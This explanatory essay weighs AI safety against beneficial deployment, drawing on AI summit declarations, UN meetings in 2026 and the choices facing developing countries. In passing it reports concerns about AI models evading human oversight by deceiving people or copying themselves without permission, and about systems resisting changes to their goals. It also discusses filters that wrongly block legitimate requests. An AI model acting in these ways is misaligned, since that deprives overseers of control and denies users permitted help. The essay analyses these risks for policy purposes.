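# AI safety and beneficial deployment: complementary goals or a trade-off?

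## What do safety and beneficial deployment mean, and how could they conflict?

When the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it added a filter that kept the model from answering almost any biology question, because good answers could have helped someone make a biological weapon. A student who asked how a cell divides could therefore get a reply from a weaker model.

In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic calls this a tradeoff that it chose knowingly. The filter involved two goals, AI safety and beneficial deployment. AI safety is the work and the rules that aim to prevent harm from AI. Beneficial deployment means using AI to serve the public, as in health, education, science or farming, including uses that the market alone would not fund. Governments, United Nations bodies and AI companies commit themselves to both, often together. In March 2024 the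 UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that would also benefit sustainable development, as Mishra reported in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). Committing to both goals in a resolution is easier than working out when advancing one also advances the other and when it sets the other back.

### Which harms, and whose benefit

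People who argue about what must be given up for safety often have different harms in mind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups. Malicious use includes scams, cyberattacks and help with weapons. Malfunctions include invented facts, faulty code and loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control. Systemic risks, such as lost jobs or weaker critical thinking, come from wide use even when every system works as its maker intended. But the report's glossary defines the safety of an AI system only in terms of misuse and malfunction, which leaves out the systemic risks.

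Other definitions of AI safety differ more widely. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find that many researchers reserve the term for catastrophes from future systems, while others treat the field as a branch of safety engineering. They argue for the simplest definition, which covers any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) restricts safety to unintended harm in settings without an adversary. Under that definition, the biology filter is not a safety measure, because it exists to stop an adversary.

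A minister may complain that safety holds up AI in hospitals, and a doctor may reply that safety is what makes the tool usable. Both can be right if the minister means tests for weapons knowledge and the doctor means preventing wrong diagnoses.

Reducing one harm from AI can increase the risk of another, so "more safety" is ambiguous unless the harm is specified. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) separates dangers that come from AI being too competent from dangers that come from its incompetence. Fixing incompetence makes a system more capable, which worries people who fear an AI takeover. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) gives a similar example. A system that holds on to its goals may be harder for a criminal to repurpose, but its resistance to change is also a risk factor for a takeover.

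Beneficial deployment is also loosely defined. The team behind Anthropic's *Beneficial Deployments* works on global health, life sciences, economic mobility and education, where the company thinks the market alone is unlikely to deliver the full benefits, and it gives partners free or discounted access. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and Daniel Privitera, who directs a research centre on AI risk, made a similar distinction in TIME in 2023, when they urged governments to pay for valuable uses that markets underrate, such as tutoring for high-school students. Both descriptions are based on purpose rather than results, and *Impact Matters!* (2026) points out that nobody evaluates the actual effects of many uses labelled "for good".

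The definition also excludes some products, so a rule that delays a shopping assistant costs its maker money without reducing beneficial deployment in this sense. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that work to promote human flourishing falls outside even their broad definition of safety, because it aims at something other than reducing harm. The two goals are therefore distinct enough to compare.

### Three claims inside the word "complementary"

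Two goals are complementary when progress on one causes progress on the other or raises its value. People who call safety and benefit complementary may mean any of three things, which are easier to distinguish with some notation. Let s be the level of safety, d the amount of beneficial use, and V(s, d) the resulting good.

- Safety causes more use: when s rises, d rises. A hospital that refused an unreliable diagnostic tool buys it once the error rate falls.
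- Safety makes each use more valuable: an extra unit of d adds more to V when s is high (in calculus, ∂²V/∂s∂d > 0). The hospital sees the same number of patients with the tool as before, but each consultation does more good.
- Better design can raise both: research widens the range of combinations of s and d that anyone can reach. This is a claim about what is possible. It does not imply that safety drives use, and strictly it falls outside the definition of "complementary".

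In practice, one of these claims can be true where another is false. A reassuring certificate can increase use of a tool without improving it, and long testing can make each use more valuable while its cost keeps the tool out of poorer clinics. The claims also need different evidence. Supporting the causal claim requires comparing how much people use a system with and without a safety measure. The claim about value requires data on outcomes per use, and the claim about design requires a comparison of old and new techniques.

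Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, make the causal claim that lasting innovation depends on safety. Bengio and Privitera make the looser claim that "we do not have to choose" between progress, safety and democratic participation. They offer four policies that serve all three: investment in beneficial uses, research on trustworthy AI, democratic oversight, and monitoring of AI development. The compatibility of these policies is a good reason to adopt them, but it doesn't show that every further step towards safety has no drawbacks. Bengio and Privitera acknowledge that limits on publishing dangerous models can leave power in the hands of a few companies. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, warn against sorting people into hostile camps, such as those for speed and those for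 caution. That seems right, because people's views are mixed, but they can still face a real trade-off between the two.

### Poor design and the limit of the possible

Suppose two hypothetical biology filters each receive 100 dangerous questions and 100 harmless ones. A crude filter that reacts to the word "virus" stops 95 of the dangerous questions but lets only 40 of the harmless ones through. A well-trained filter also stops 95 dangerous questions but lets 90 harmless ones through. The crude filter blocks 50 more harmless questions because it is poorly designed, and it stops no more dangerous ones.

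If nobody can build a better filter, the operator can still make this one stricter (99 dangerous questions stopped, 75 harmless ones answered) or looser (85 and 97). Stopping more dangerous questions then means answering fewer harmless ones, and vice versa. The line through these points is the frontier, the limit of what is possible. Trade-offs also depend on the tools available, so an operator who has only the crude filter faces one too, but research can remove much of it.

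It is disputed whether most real systems face a trade-off between safety and usefulness. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) argues that for AI agents used in businesses, better controls allow more deployment over most of the practical range, and only an overly strict policy reduces usefulness. For these agents, it rejects what it describes as the usual assumption, that systems sit on a downward-sloping frontier where more safety means less usefulness.

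Some conflict may survive any improvement in design. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, study a game with a defender, an attacker whose gain is always the defender's loss, and an AI that advises them. The two players have limited computing ability, the attacker can compute at least as much as the defender, and the AI does not know who is asking. They prove that three conditions cannot hold together:

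- the AI always tells the defender enough to work out her best strategy;
- in at least one game, the attacker still knows too little to work out his;
- both players see the same advice.

The proof uses the fact that, in almost every game of this type, anyone who knows the defender's best strategy can find the attacker's by solving a set of linear equations. Mathematicians believe this is easier than finding either strategy from scratch, so fully helping one side also fully helps the other.

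In a simpler example of theirs, a treasure lies in one of two places, and an attacker and a defender each pick one. If only one of them picks correctly, that player takes the whole treasure; otherwise they split it equally. Without advice, each can expect half. If only the defender is told the location, she can expect three quarters, because she gets all of the treasure when the attacker guesses wrong and half when he guesses right. If both are told, she can expect half, the same as without advice.

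Design still matters for an AI adviser that cannot tell its users apart, because it can sometimes do better by selecting what it reveals. Another of their games has four equally likely situations. Only the defender can use the facts in two of them, and only the attacker can in the other two. An AI that reveals everything leaves the defender at one half, but one that reveals the facts only in the situations that favour her raises her to three quarters and gives the attacker nothing he can use.

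The theorem covers only pure conflict and complete help, so it does not show how much help must be given up for a little more safety. The conflict also depends on the AI not knowing who is asking. Trusted access, which gives vetted users capabilities that the public does not get, could therefore reduce the conflict as long as attackers cannot easily pass as defenders.

### How the goals get in each other's way, and how they help

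Safety can reduce beneficial deployment through five channels.

- Cost. Tests, monitoring and staff take money that could have paid for wider use. Mattsson and colleagues use the term "safety tax" for a related loss, when developers deliberately make advice less useful.
- Delay. A developer that waits for better safeguards serves everyone later.
- Blocked uses. A filter produces false positives, legitimate requests that it wrongly stops or diverts. In biology these are hard to avoid, since the makers of a live vaccine have to grow the very pathogen they want to defeat.
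- Restricted access. A company may keep a model from some users or countries, or decline to publish its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Open weights help researchers with few resources, but nobody can recall them after release.
- Political attention. A minister's time and a summit's agenda are finite, and hours on catastrophic risk are hours away from clinics and schools. The competition runs the other way as well.

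A developer can accept one of these drawbacks to avoid another. Anthropic blocked nearly all of biology to avoid a delay of weeks or months for everyone else, and trusted access replaces a block on everyone with a restriction on most users.

Support runs through four channels.

- Trust. People adopt a technology they do not understand, Wiaterek and colleagues argue, because they believe that it will work reliably and will not hurt them.
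- Fewer accidents. An accident harms its victims, and it may also frighten other users or provoke a ban.
- Proof that a product works. A careful test of a medical tool finds dangerous errors and also measures whether patients gain. When tests predict real use badly, a problem that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evaluation gap, buyers and safety officials are equally in the dark.
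- AI used for defence. A model that finds software flaws so that owners can repair them is a beneficial use and a safety measure at once. Bengio and Privitera, who favour such work, add that the same advances could become a weapon in the wrong hands.

Help can also flow from use to safety, since wide use brings to light failures that no laboratory test produced.

### Who decides, and over what period

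The balance among these channels depends on whether one considers a single model, a company, a state or the world. If a company delays a model for three months to run extra tests, nobody benefits from that model until the tests end, and the company may lose customers to a rival. The loss to the state is small if its hospitals can use the rival's model, and the result for the world depends on whether the rival is careful too.

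AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and decide who may use them. A company that tests more than its rivals pays for all the extra testing, but its rivals get much of the benefit. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) cites a formal model of a race in which competition leads developers to skimp on safety. But a company can do some safety work without losing its lead. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international meeting of scientists, compares some of this work to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus cooperate on safety information because neither gains much by keeping it secret.

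States have a similar fear of falling behind. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that dropping safeguards does not help them, because AI technology spreads too quickly for any lead to last. If so, part of the trade-off governments believe they face does not exist. But if even a short lead can be decisive, the fear is reasonable, and only an agreement among states would ease it.

Several governments have set up national AI safety institutes, public bodies that evaluate advanced models. Their international network, founded in 2024, was previously called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Under that name, it wrote in its mission statement that a common approach to safety would let countries at every stage of development share the benefits of AI. The network's name now refers to measurement, evaluation and science instead of safety. *International evaluation best practice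 and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the British institute, AISI, ties both trust and adoption to understanding how AI systems behave.

Globally, political leaders meet at a series of AI summits. The series began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, with Geneva to follow in 2027 (Rediff, *Switzerland to Host 2027 Global AI Summit in Geneva*). A United Nations scientific panel on AI presented its first report to governments at a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, IISD reported. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technologies, organises the yearly AI for Good summit in Geneva, which it describes as a platform for AI solutions, skills, standards and policy (ITU, 2026).

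The balance also depends on the period considered. Over one year, the drawbacks of safety are easy to see, such as later releases, refused requests and bills for tests. Most of the support that safety gives to deployment comes later and is harder to see, because trust builds slowly and prevented accidents go unrecorded. Over twenty years, a three-month delay may hardly matter, except to patients who could not wait. But a longer view does not always favour more safety, because a rule that suits this year's models may stay in force after better safeguards have made it pointless, and the losses it causes then grow every year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for proof.

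## How have AI summits and UN meetings framed the two goals?

Britain held the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, France the AI Action Summit in February 2025, and India the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The declarations are a closer check than the names on whether governments lost interest in safety, since diplomats negotiate such texts almost word by word. They show what governments were willing to sign together at the global level over less than three years, which can differ from what the same governments do at home.

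### Bletchley and Seoul

At Bletchley Park, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, published by the UK government (2023). They wrote that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through deliberate misuse or by failing to follow human intent. They worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

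Yet the declaration opens with benefits. The governments wrote that AI could transform human wellbeing, peace and prosperity, and that "to realise this" it should be safe. They were claiming that the benefits depend on safety, but they gave no evidence for this and named no case in which a safety measure might hold a benefit back. They came closest when they asked countries to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. Regulation needs to be proportionate only if it can have drawbacks, so the request implies that a trade-off is possible.

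The governments' promises on benefits were also vaguer than their plans on safety. They welcomed policies to help developing countries with capacity-building, which means gaining the skills, computing power, data and institutions to use and govern AI. But both items on their agenda dealt with frontier risk. They planned to build a shared scientific understanding of the dangers and to develop national policies to keep people safe, including tools for testing models.

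The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced two texts. Leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI*, published by the UK government (2024). They called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals". This claim is weaker than the one at Bletchley, because goals that obstruct each other are also inter-related. The leaders did not repeat the warning of catastrophe.

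Their ministers went into far more detail a day later. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, 27 countries and the EU described two kinds of severe risk. A model might give real help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work out the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the summit in France. China's government was not a party to either text.

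The same ministers supported using AI in welfare, education and health care, giving small firms and universities easier access to AI resources, and doing joint research with developing countries. They did not specify funding amounts or dates for any of these.

At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies, including OpenAI and the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai, agreed to publish frameworks explaining how they would measure the risks of their frontier models and which risks they would treat as intolerable. According to the UK government, they also committed to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not bring the risks below their thresholds. The trade-off is more explicit here than in any other commitment from the summit series, because a company that kept this promise would give up a model and its benefits if it could not make the model safe enough. The weakness is that each company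 sets its own thresholds, with advice from governments where it sees fit, and so decides for itself when it must stop.

### Paris and New Delhi

The Paris summit ended on 11 February 2025 with a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. *AI Action Summit* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) reported that India, China, the European Commission and more than 50 other countries signed it, and described discussion of AI's risks as sidelined. The signatories backed a platform for AI in the public interest and new observatories to track AI's energy use and its effects on jobs. They kept the earlier argument that AI's benefits depend on advancing trust and safety, and praised the work done at Bletchley and Seoul. But they set none of the thresholds that the ministers in Seoul had planned, and did not mention catastrophic harm.

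The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the summit's declaration. JD Vance, the American vice president, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He added that he was not dismissing all safety concerns, but wanted to focus on opportunity. This is an argument about political attention more than a claim that safe systems are less useful. He also suspected that big companies sometimes ask for safety rules to keep out smaller rivals. Where that is true, dropping a rule reduces safety very little, but someone has to show this for each rule.

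Britain objected for nearly the opposite reason. Its government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address the harder questions of national security. The British complaint was therefore partly that the text said too little about danger, although commentators often describe the two refusals as a joint retreat from the consensus of 2023.

A year later in New Delhi, the United States, China and the United Kingdom all endorsed the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade. Reports give different totals for the number of endorsers, mainly because the list kept growing. India's IT minister first announced 86 countries and two international organisations, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days, according to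 IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). That made 89 countries and two organisations, and the Indian government's magazine, New India Samachar, still gave a total of 91 in March in *The world adopted the New Delhi AI Declaration* (2026).

The Delhi declaration does not contain the words "safe", "safety", "risk" or "harm". In a passage on "Secure and Trusted AI", the governments call secure, trustworthy and robust AI "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits". The declaration therefore still presents the two goals as complementary, but it refers to security instead of safety. This substitution is odd because the working group that prepared the subject was called "Safe and Trusted AI", according to *India AI Impact Summit 2026* on Sunil Abraham's website. The change may have helped to win the American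 signature, but the published text does not show who asked for it.

Safety lost its place in the New Delhi Declaration, but the text created no firm obligations on beneficial deployment either. The governments wanted affordable access to AI resources, wider use of AI in science, and training for workers and officials. They listed several initiatives, including a charter on spreading access to AI, a shared collection of successful uses and a network of scientific institutions. All were voluntary, and the governments only "take note" of most of them. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) judged the week big on investment and thinner on binding commitments.

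Companies also made new voluntary promises in Delhi, called the Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Under the first, they would share anonymised statistics on how people use AI to inform policy on jobs and skills. The second covers tests of how well AI works in different languages, cultures and practical settings. Companies and governments would jointly develop data and benchmarks for under-represented languages, as Global Government Forum reported in *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*.

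The language tests could serve both goals. A health assistant that gives sound advice in English but wrong advice in Hindi is less useful and more dangerous, and testing it in Hindi would reveal both problems. But these commitments require much less of a company than those from Seoul, because no test result would oblige it to withhold a model.

### The United Nations in 2026

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus to create two bodies on AI. One is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting open to every member state. The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity.

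The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries came, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* puts total attendance above 3,000, with more than 60 ministers. The United Nations had proposed four themes:

- the opportunities and wider implications of AI;
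- bridging AI divides, through capacity-building and access;
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including how well different countries' rules fit together;
- human rights, transparency and human oversight.

Safety was thus one of four themes, formally equal to the others, but it was less prominent in the conclusions. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement observed by the two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights, and the need for cooperation. None of them deals with the safety of frontier models, though the co-chairs do address harm under human rights, where they stress the protection of children.

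The co-chairs also said that AI's opportunities have to be "weighed against its risks", and that countries need to build their own capacity as well as gain access. Weighing one against the other suggests a trade-off, so the co-chairs came closer to acknowledging a conflict than the leaders in Seoul or New Delhi had.

Speakers at the Dialogue mostly presented the two goals together. In one speech, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for greater access to AI for the billions of people it has left out and wanted any agreement to prioritise safety, especially children's, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair, hoped to turn AI into a "global public good" while ensuring "safety by design", IT-Online (2026) reported. Neither said what should happen if wide access to a model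 made it harder to control.

The harms speakers worried about had also partly changed. The signatories at Bletchley worried about biotechnology and loss of control, while Guterres emphasised manipulation and abuse of children. The leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, had called for a safer digital space for minors a few weeks earlier, at their summit in Évian. Protecting children from chatbots is safety work, but it does little to prevent a biological attack.

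In the consultations before the meeting, governments put capacity-building first while most other groups put safety first, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The United States sent a White House adviser, who stressed adoption and economic growth. The EU's representative asked for an independent scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom.

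The Scientific Panel was meant to provide that baseline. The General Assembly asked it for a single yearly report on opportunities, risks and impacts that would inform policy without prescribing it. The preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, covers seven domains, and the United Nations (2026) lists applications in health, education and farming alongside security, human rights and the reliability of AI systems. By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not assess AI's benefits.

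Governments that care mainly about hospitals and schools have a reason to read a joint report, and they find the risks in the same document. A joint report can also show where the two subjects depend on the same facts. But it can describe opportunities and risks side by side without working out how much opportunity a country gives up to reduce risk. The panel's co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations, which leaves governments to weigh the two. Tanner and colleagues explain that the co-chairs feared recommendations would politicise the evidence.

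Yoshua Bengio, one of the co-chairs, warned that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. His co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, said that humanity would miss out on the promised gains on the present path, and that "the forces driving AI forward are not the forces that will deliver its benefits". If she is right, relaxing safety rules would speed up the industry without doing much for the uses that the public most needs, so even someone who cared only about benefits would have little reason to support it.

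Catastrophic risk was again central when AI scientists and company heads briefed a high-level UN Security Council meeting in New York in September 2026. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio named catastrophic misuse, concentrated power and loss of control as the main threats. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, spoke of a discovery that might one day help gene therapy and then of biological weapons. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. Under his rule, as under the Seoul commitments, some systems and their potential benefits might have to wait.

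### A partnership for opportunity

The United States had meanwhile offered other countries its own text at a summit it hosted in June 2026. The summit was for Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other things AI depends on. Bean reports in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that 35 economies signed the joint statement, and notes that critics call the wider initiative unfocused and centred on the United States.

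In the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, the signatories support "pro-innovation" regulation, investment in data centres, cross-border venture capital and the joint export of American and allied AI technology. They do not mention safety, risk or harm. They want "secure and trusted" AI, the same two adjectives used in Delhi, though here "trusted" refers largely to trust between trading partners.

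The text also omits the word "benefit" and doesn't mention health, education, farming or developing countries. The signatories expect prosperity to come from private companies, open markets and new infrastructure. They may well be right, but prosperity of this kind is not the same as beneficial deployment. The text offers no more to a clinic in a poor district than to a safety researcher, so the partnership doesn't represent the benefit side of a debate in which Bletchley was the safety side.

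China has been building an alternative. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, and Chinese officials released a cooperation plan whose areas include computing, open ecosystems and security governance. China and the United States now both offer technology to attract partners, so Vance's fear of losing focus on opportunity seems less pressing than it may have been in Paris.

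### Displaced or absorbed?

One reading of this history is that the pursuit of growth pushed safety off the agenda. Another is that safety became part of a wider programme that more countries could support. A count of words provides some evidence for the first reading.

| Text | safe, safety | risk, risks | benefit, benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 15 | 18 | 2 |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), 2024 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
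| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| AI Opportunity Partnership, 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These counts exclude titles and lists of signatories, and they include "risk-based" as a use of "risk". The Seoul text is little more than half as long as the Bletchley text, so the density of safety language did not fall. However, four of Seoul's twelve uses are in the names of meetings or documents. A more elaborate table on Sunil Abraham's website also covers Paris, but its numbers are unreliable. It lists 82 uses of "safe" and "safety" for Bletchley, more than five times the actual number, and none of "open" for Delhi, although the governments praise open-source applications in their Delhi text.

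A word count misses Delhi's passage on secure AI, though security partly overlaps with safety. A system can resist every outside attacker and still deceive its own operators, which was one of the dangers that worried ministers in Seoul. If later governments had absorbed that concern, the Delhi text would probably mention it in some form, but it doesn't. The clearest loss is the plan for thresholds, a specific task with a deadline, which leaders in Paris and New Delhi did not take up.

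Some of the change in wording comes from the larger membership. Bletchley had 28 countries, and more than three times as many endorsed Delhi's declaration. Most of the newcomers have no frontier AI company to supervise, and declarations with more signatories are usually blander. So the wording could have shifted even if no government at Bletchley had changed its mind.

Much of the safety work continued outside the declarations. The science report, whose interim version ministers welcomed in Seoul, has become a series, with an edition in 2026. A February 2025 update to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more companies joined the Seoul commitments. The national institutes still work together in their network, though it has dropped "safety" from its name. Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise saw growing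 agreement across forums about AI's risks, and attributed it partly to the international safety report and the UN panel's report.

Each reading therefore fits a different setting. In the summit declarations, leaders pushed catastrophic risk aside in favor of other topics. At the UN, governments made safety part of a wider agenda, though with more emphasis on children and rights. The most technical work moved to scientists, institutes and companies, who are probably more competent to do it. But experts cannot commit a government to anything, and the leaders in Delhi did not use their power to do so.

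Summit declarations are a poor guide to policy. The United States left safety out of its diplomacy while arranging to examine models at home. In June 2026, the month of its opportunity partnership, it issued an order creating a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to certain frontier models before release. The order does not directly mention testing, as Tanner and colleagues point out, but in May a federal centre had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before deployment. The EU backed all four summit texts but postponed its own rules for high-risk AI by 16 months.

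A declaration can show which phrases governments could all accept at the time, and comparing declarations over time shows when a phrase stopped being acceptable to at least one of them. This is useful evidence about diplomacy, but only a country's laws, budgets and inspections can show whether it is giving up benefits for safety or the reverse.

### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the title "Bridging Innovation and Trust". A Swiss minister has said that the aims reinforce one another. This is a stronger claim than the one at Bletchley, where safety was a condition for benefits, because it implies both that trust would lead people to use AI more and that new uses would give them more reason to trust it.

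The second half depends on how the new uses turn out. Patients may be more willing to accept a new hospital tool if the last one worked well, and will be less willing if it failed. Trust is also different from safety, so a summit that aimed only at trust could succeed through good publicity.

The UN Dialogue will hold its second session in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, about seven weeks before the Geneva summit opens. The Scientific Panel's next report will be available for that session, giving delegates new evidence.

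## Must developing countries choose between safety and access to benefits?

In more than 1,500 written submissions before the July 2026 Global Dialogue, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The questionnaire does not support the conclusion that poorer countries want access to AI and would leave safety to others.

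The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, quotes the question in its reply. Respondents had to name their "priorities for urgent action and active engagement" by picking up to four of the seven topics that make up the Dialogue's four themes.

Respondents could pick both safety and capacity-building, so they did not have to choose between them. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, picked both, though it also argued that governance should not constrain early adoption. Respondents were also choosing what they would work on themselves. A ministry that trains civil servants might pick capacity-building because training is its job, even if it is very worried about AI.

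ITU gave no percentages with the ranking, so the gap could be large or tiny, and it did not separate rich governments from poor ones. According to *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026), more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group. Some of the support for safety therefore probably came from developing countries. In its submission to the United Nations, the Global Digital Justice Forum, a coalition from the global South, chose safety and cited fast-growing evidence of harm. The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) wanted money for capacity-building and local research, and a broader idea of safety that includes harms people in the South already suffer.

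Governments outside the rich world also disagree with one another. At the General Assembly in September 2026, Nigeria's vice president said his country refused "to surrender our technological future to paranoia", while Türkiye's president wanted a UN convention on AI (Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026). Pakistan's foreign minister took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". These governments share an interest in access. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) identifies universal access to AI, and the ability to set conditions on it, as the only recurring theme in July that could produce commitments.

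### The case that the choice is false

*AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries* (Wiaterek and Perlo, 2025) makes the fullest argument that developing countries do not have to choose. "Global Majority" refers to the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and other regions where most people live. The paper argues that a country with AI laws, a safety agency and trained staff is better prepared to build an AI industry, because it can protect its institutions from attacks and accidents, give people grounds to trust AI, and check that models work in its own languages. It even calls safety and security prerequisites for development.

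The best evidence concerns weak institutions. In 2022, criminals attacked more than 20 government agencies in Costa Rica with ransomware, software that locks up files until the victim pays. The government declared a national emergency, and the attack cost the economy about 2.4% of a year's output, according to the commentary by Wiaterek and colleagues. AI can make such attacks cheaper, which makes defences more valuable. But Costa Rica's losses are evidence for ordinary cybersecurity, such as backups and prompt repairs, which a country needs whether or not it adopts AI. The commentary also puts the cost of cybercrime to African countries in 2021 at 10% of their output, or $4.12 billion. That estimate is unusable because the continent's output was well over $2 trillion, so $4.12 billion would be less than 0.2% of it.

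A model that has learned mostly from English text may make mistakes in Hausa or Quechua that its maker never looks for. A local team that finds them makes the model both safer and more useful. Wiaterek and Perlo also want researchers to measure how AI affects the informal economy, where workers have no contracts and official statistics miss most activity. These are sensible priorities, but neither text includes an estimate of how much such testing would cost or how many more people would use a model afterwards.

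The argument about trust rests on an analogy with M-PESA, a Kenyan service for sending money by mobile phone. Wiaterek and colleagues credit its success to institutional backing and strong security, but their account is incomplete. When M-PESA started in 2007, Kenya's central bank let it go ahead with a letter of no objection, on conditions that included keeping customers' money in a trust account. Parliament didn't pass a law on payment systems until 2011, and detailed regulations followed in 2014. Kenya combined one well-chosen protection with considerable freedom, so people who favour light regulation can cite M-PESA just as fairly.

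India's digital public infrastructure, the shared identity and payment systems that the commentary presents as safe from the outset, raises a similar difficulty. India had enrolled close to a billion people in Aadhaar, its biometric identity system, before parliament passed a dedicated law for it in 2016. The state also owns and runs Aadhaar, whereas a country that adopts a foreign AI model can rarely change how the model works.

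The argument about trust has a further problem. Wiaterek and colleagues write that public trust in AI is already high across the Global Majority because people see practical benefits. If so, lack of trust is not holding back adoption there today. Safety work might still protect that trust from a later scandal, but the benefit is long-term, and a minister has to pay for the work out of this year's budget.

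The conference proceedings include only an extended abstract of Wiaterek and Perlo's paper, which mentions a reply to alternative views but doesn't give it. Their recommendations do contain an answer to the objection about cost. Regional bodies such as the African AI Council could pool scientific talent, and national researchers could concentrate on local problems instead of repeating work done elsewhere. This would make safety cheaper but not free, so the claim that safety and development "are not trade-offs" is too strong. Their examples show that some safety measures pay for themselves, which is a good reason to start with those.

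### What caution costs a poor country

Rich countries have far more money for AI than poor ones. António Guterres told the Dialogue that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars in the previous year, and that public investment in AI capacity for developing countries was "a rounding error" by comparison (United Nations, *Setting the Scene*). The United States holds roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%, which leaves about a tenth for all other countries, according to figures from the UN's scientific panel that Tanner and colleagues cite. If a ministry has ten people who understand machine learning and assigns two of them to safety tests, it has a fifth fewer for other work.

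Waiting also does more harm where the alternative to AI is worse. Suppose 100 people have tuberculosis. Specialists reading X-rays would find 90 of them, an AI tool would find 75, and nurses with neither would find 40. A city hospital that relied on the tool instead of its specialists would miss 15 more cases, but a rural district with no specialists would miss 35 more without the tool. If the government requires the tool to match a specialist before anyone may use it, the rule will protect patients in the city but harm those in the countryside.

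These numbers are invented and leave out false alarms, but they show why a poor country can reasonably accept a less accurate tool than a rich country would. The poor country first needs to know whether the tool works on its own equipment. If the tool does badly on the district's old X-ray machines and finds only 30 cases, the nurses would have done better alone. A trial on a few hundred local X-rays could reveal this in weeks. That trial is worth running, but spending another two years testing for rare errors might not be.

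A poor country can leave some of the most expensive safety work to others. If Britain's AI Security Institute finds that a frontier model helps people make weapons, and publishes the finding, Kenya does not have to repeat the experiment. But a country that relies on foreign tests also relies on foreigners' decisions about who gets the model. Those decisions can change suddenly, as they did in June 2026 when the United States placed an embargo on Anthropic's latest models.

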